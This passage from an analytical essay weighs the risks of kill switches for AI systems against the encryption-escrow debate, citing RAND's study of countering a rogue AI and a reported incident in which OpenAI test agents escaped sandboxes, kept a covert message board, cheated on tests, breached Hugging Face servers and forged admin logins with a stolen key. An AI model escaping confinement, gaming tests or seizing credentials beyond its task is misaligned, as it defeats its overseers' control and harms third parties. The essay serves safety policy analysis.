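Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford announced her white paper answering Rosenstein in *New Paper on The Risks of "Responsible Encryption"* (2018). Techdirt's *White Paper Points Out Just How Irresponsible 'Responsible Encryption' Is* (2018) summarised one of her arguments, that police would need their key far more often than a manufacturer needs its update key. The cryptographers gave Ozzie the same answer. Cato Institute's *Has Ray Ozzie Solved Going Dark Problem* added that a thief can't use an update key without putting a false update on somebody's device, where people may well find it and revoke the key. Decryption leaves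 no such trace, so a decryption key is worth more to a thief and needs more expensive protection.

Both replies are good arguments against escrow, but they make a key for emergency halt orders look comparatively safe. Like an update key, it is a signing key that its holders rarely need, and victims notice when a thief uses it. Noticing helps less with a halt key, though, because a false order to halt every chip does much of its harm at once, whereas a false update may do little harm before someone catches it. Neither reply makes a key that signs running licences look safe, because that key is in constant use and a thief can exploit it quietly.

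### How much a formal stop adds

| Where | Who can stop AI there now | What a formal stop adds |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Staff, by suspending accounts or shutting down models | A faster control over more systems at once, and perhaps a channel for government orders |
| Data centre | The operator, by cutting power or connections | A channel for government orders, and perhaps a remote switch |
| Chip | The manufacturer, through firmware that the owner has to install | Power over many owners' chips without their consent |

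A kill switch would add fairly little risk at the provider, because a company-wide control would mostly save time for an intruder who already had an administrator's login. The added risk at the data centre depends on whether staff carry out the order themselves, as with the British amendment. If the ministry can turn off the power from its own offices, anyone who breaks into the ministry can too.

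A formal kill switch adds the most risk at the chip level. Without one, a manufacturer that wanted to disable its customers' chips through an update would have to persuade them to install it, and the other customers would have a warning once the first data centre failed. A built-in switch that works without the owner's consent removes that protection.

A kill switch may also add another key to guard. *Apple's Cloud Key Vault*, on Schneier on Security, made this point about police access to Apple's system, which would have needed a second set of signing keys in repeated use. If a chip's update key and a separate stop key each have an independent 1 per cent chance of theft a year, the chance that a thief gets at least one within ten years is 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the update key alone. Signing stop orders with the update key would avoid the need for a second key, but a regulator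 would then have to ask the manufacturer to sign every order.

### What people would lose by refusing

The FBI dropped its case against Apple in March 2016, after an outside party found another way into the phone. Ford had doubted that the phone mattered much, because the attackers were dead and the FBI already had plenty of data about their contacts. The attackers had also destroyed their personal phones but not this one, which belonged to an employer. In cases like that, cryptographers could say that refusing exceptional access did little to hinder the police.

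Kill switches also have substitutes, as long as the AI is in a known place. A government can write to a cooperative company, as the US government did in June, or send the police to an uncooperative data centre on its own soil. But the British government thought a domestic stop would achieve little against models running abroad, and neither substitute would work on an AI system that had copied itself to computers around the world.

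In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, looked for methods that might work against a rogue AI worldwide and that the United States could use at short notice without other countries' help, and examined three.

The most drastic option was to explode nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would deliver a strong pulse to only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions. Even then, nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid around them failed. The attack would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers.

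Vermeer also considered shutting down the internet. The most practical route might be through the Domain Name System's root servers, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them are headquartered in the United States. But other computers store copies of their records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could use numerical addresses instead of names. Physically disconnecting everything would be even harder, because there are over a thousand exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. A successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet, while banks, emergency services and much else struggled to operate.

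The third option was to fight the AI with other software. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thought these more likely to work than the other two options, but neither kind exists, and a program capable of deleting a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

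Ideally, he would have given the vermin a kill switch so that people could get rid of them after the crisis. But he called the switch optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover it and use it to eliminate the vermin. Cryptographers make the same argument against exceptional access, and here it appears in a study of what to do when there is no good way to stop an AI.

Vermeer gave no prices or probabilities, and he concluded that none of the existing tools was likely to be reliable. A country without kill switches would still have options besides nuclear weapons. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, but wrote that they would probably be better wherever specific targets could be identified. He also left hardware-based options for later work, so he did not compare his three options with a shutdown mechanism built into chips.

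Vermeer's scenario begins when the AI has already spread or is about to. By then a provider's kill switch might also be too late, and a chip-level stop would work only on chips that had one. The study therefore strongly supports stopping a dangerous system early, but offers weaker support for any particular device. Vermeer emphasised prevention and plans agreed with other countries before a crisis.

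Refusing a formal stop would mainly make shutdowns slower and remove any chance of reaching owners who won't cooperate and can't be found. As a rough calculation, suppose a formal stop adds a 1 per cent chance each year that someone maliciously halts the earlier example's 100,000 accelerators for two days, which would cost the owner $14.4 million. The expected loss is $144,000 a year. If a genuine emergency comes once in ten years, the stop breaks even by preventing an average of $1.44 million of damage each time. That is less than 2 per cent of the $100 million in damage that the American bill counts as a grave incident.

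If a malicious stop could permanently ruin the chips, the expected loss would be $30 million a year, and the kill switch would have to prevent $300 million of damage in each emergency to offset that loss. Counting customers' losses would raise both figures.

### When the AI is the intruder

In the disputes over encryption, the suspect whose messages the police wanted was seldom the person expected to steal the key, but an AI can be both the system to be shut down and the one that steals the key. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that should have been confined but became capable intruders, though nobody had told them to attack anyone outside.

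In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents could still reach an internal service that supplied software packages. In May, agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another there, and some had used the service to reach the internet. During the July test, agents rebuilt this message board after OpenAI had unknowingly wiped it, found another way out of their sandboxes, and looked for the answers to the test.

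The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online, and flaws they found themselves, to run code on 41 of its servers and copy four private collections of source code. The break-in did not improve their scores. Most had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating, but wrongly believed that the test would also check their method.

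The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without a kill switch and without knowing who was behind it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer and did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. For those four days, a government with the power to halt any AI system in the world would not have known which one to halt. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, also identified attribution as a key need.

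The agents were also active inside OpenAI. On 13 July they stole the key that the package service used to sign administrators' logins, and forged a login that the service accepted. Six days later, agents running on a different model found a copy of the key that the earlier agents had left behind, and used it to forge another login. That key couldn't halt a data centre, but a stop key works in much the same way.

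The events of 19 July support both sides of the kill-switch argument. A security alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents took administrator-level control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. A faster stop would have prevented at least some of this. But the secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool, and if the company had kept a stop key in the same place, the agents would probably have obtained it too.

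The agents were trying to pass a test throughout, and none of this means that they were trying to avoid being switched off. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automated graders. An AI system that was trying to keep running would have an obvious reason to disable the stop or forge its own licences, and it might have the skill. The stop would then be least reliable in the emergencies it was built for, and drills with well-behaved systems wouldn't reveal the problem. If it worked in only half of all real emergencies, the damage it would need to prevent in the cheaper example would double to $2.88 million, which is still a small part of a $100 million incident.

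### Half an hour to decide

OpenAI could have stopped the agents much earlier with the powers it already had. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't understand their significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, a decision that a better switch wouldn't have changed.

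The company's new rule might have, since OpenAI now expects staff to pause whatever set off a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff apparently carried on when in doubt. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. That would bring the arrangement closer to permission-to-run, since a suspicious test would continue only if a person vouched for it.

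OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the company had improved the monitor with hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour, so it may be less effective against new kinds.

Half an hour may also be too long. On 11 July, agents were sharing Hugging Face's live credentials on their message board just 29 minutes after an agent placed a harmful file on the site. That speed is a strong reason to want the fully automatic shutdowns that OpenAI is working towards, even though outsiders may find them easier to trigger. A false alarm does little harm when it pauses an internal test, but the same rule would be much harder to accept for a model that hospitals were using.

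OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that AI models may attack "the control environment itself", and to use several independent controls so that an intruder has to defeat all of them. For a kill switch, this means keeping its credentials and network connections out of reach of the AI it is supposed to stop, and having a cruder backup. A manual circuit breaker has no key for an AI or a foreign hacker to steal, but it needs someone in the building who is willing to pull it.
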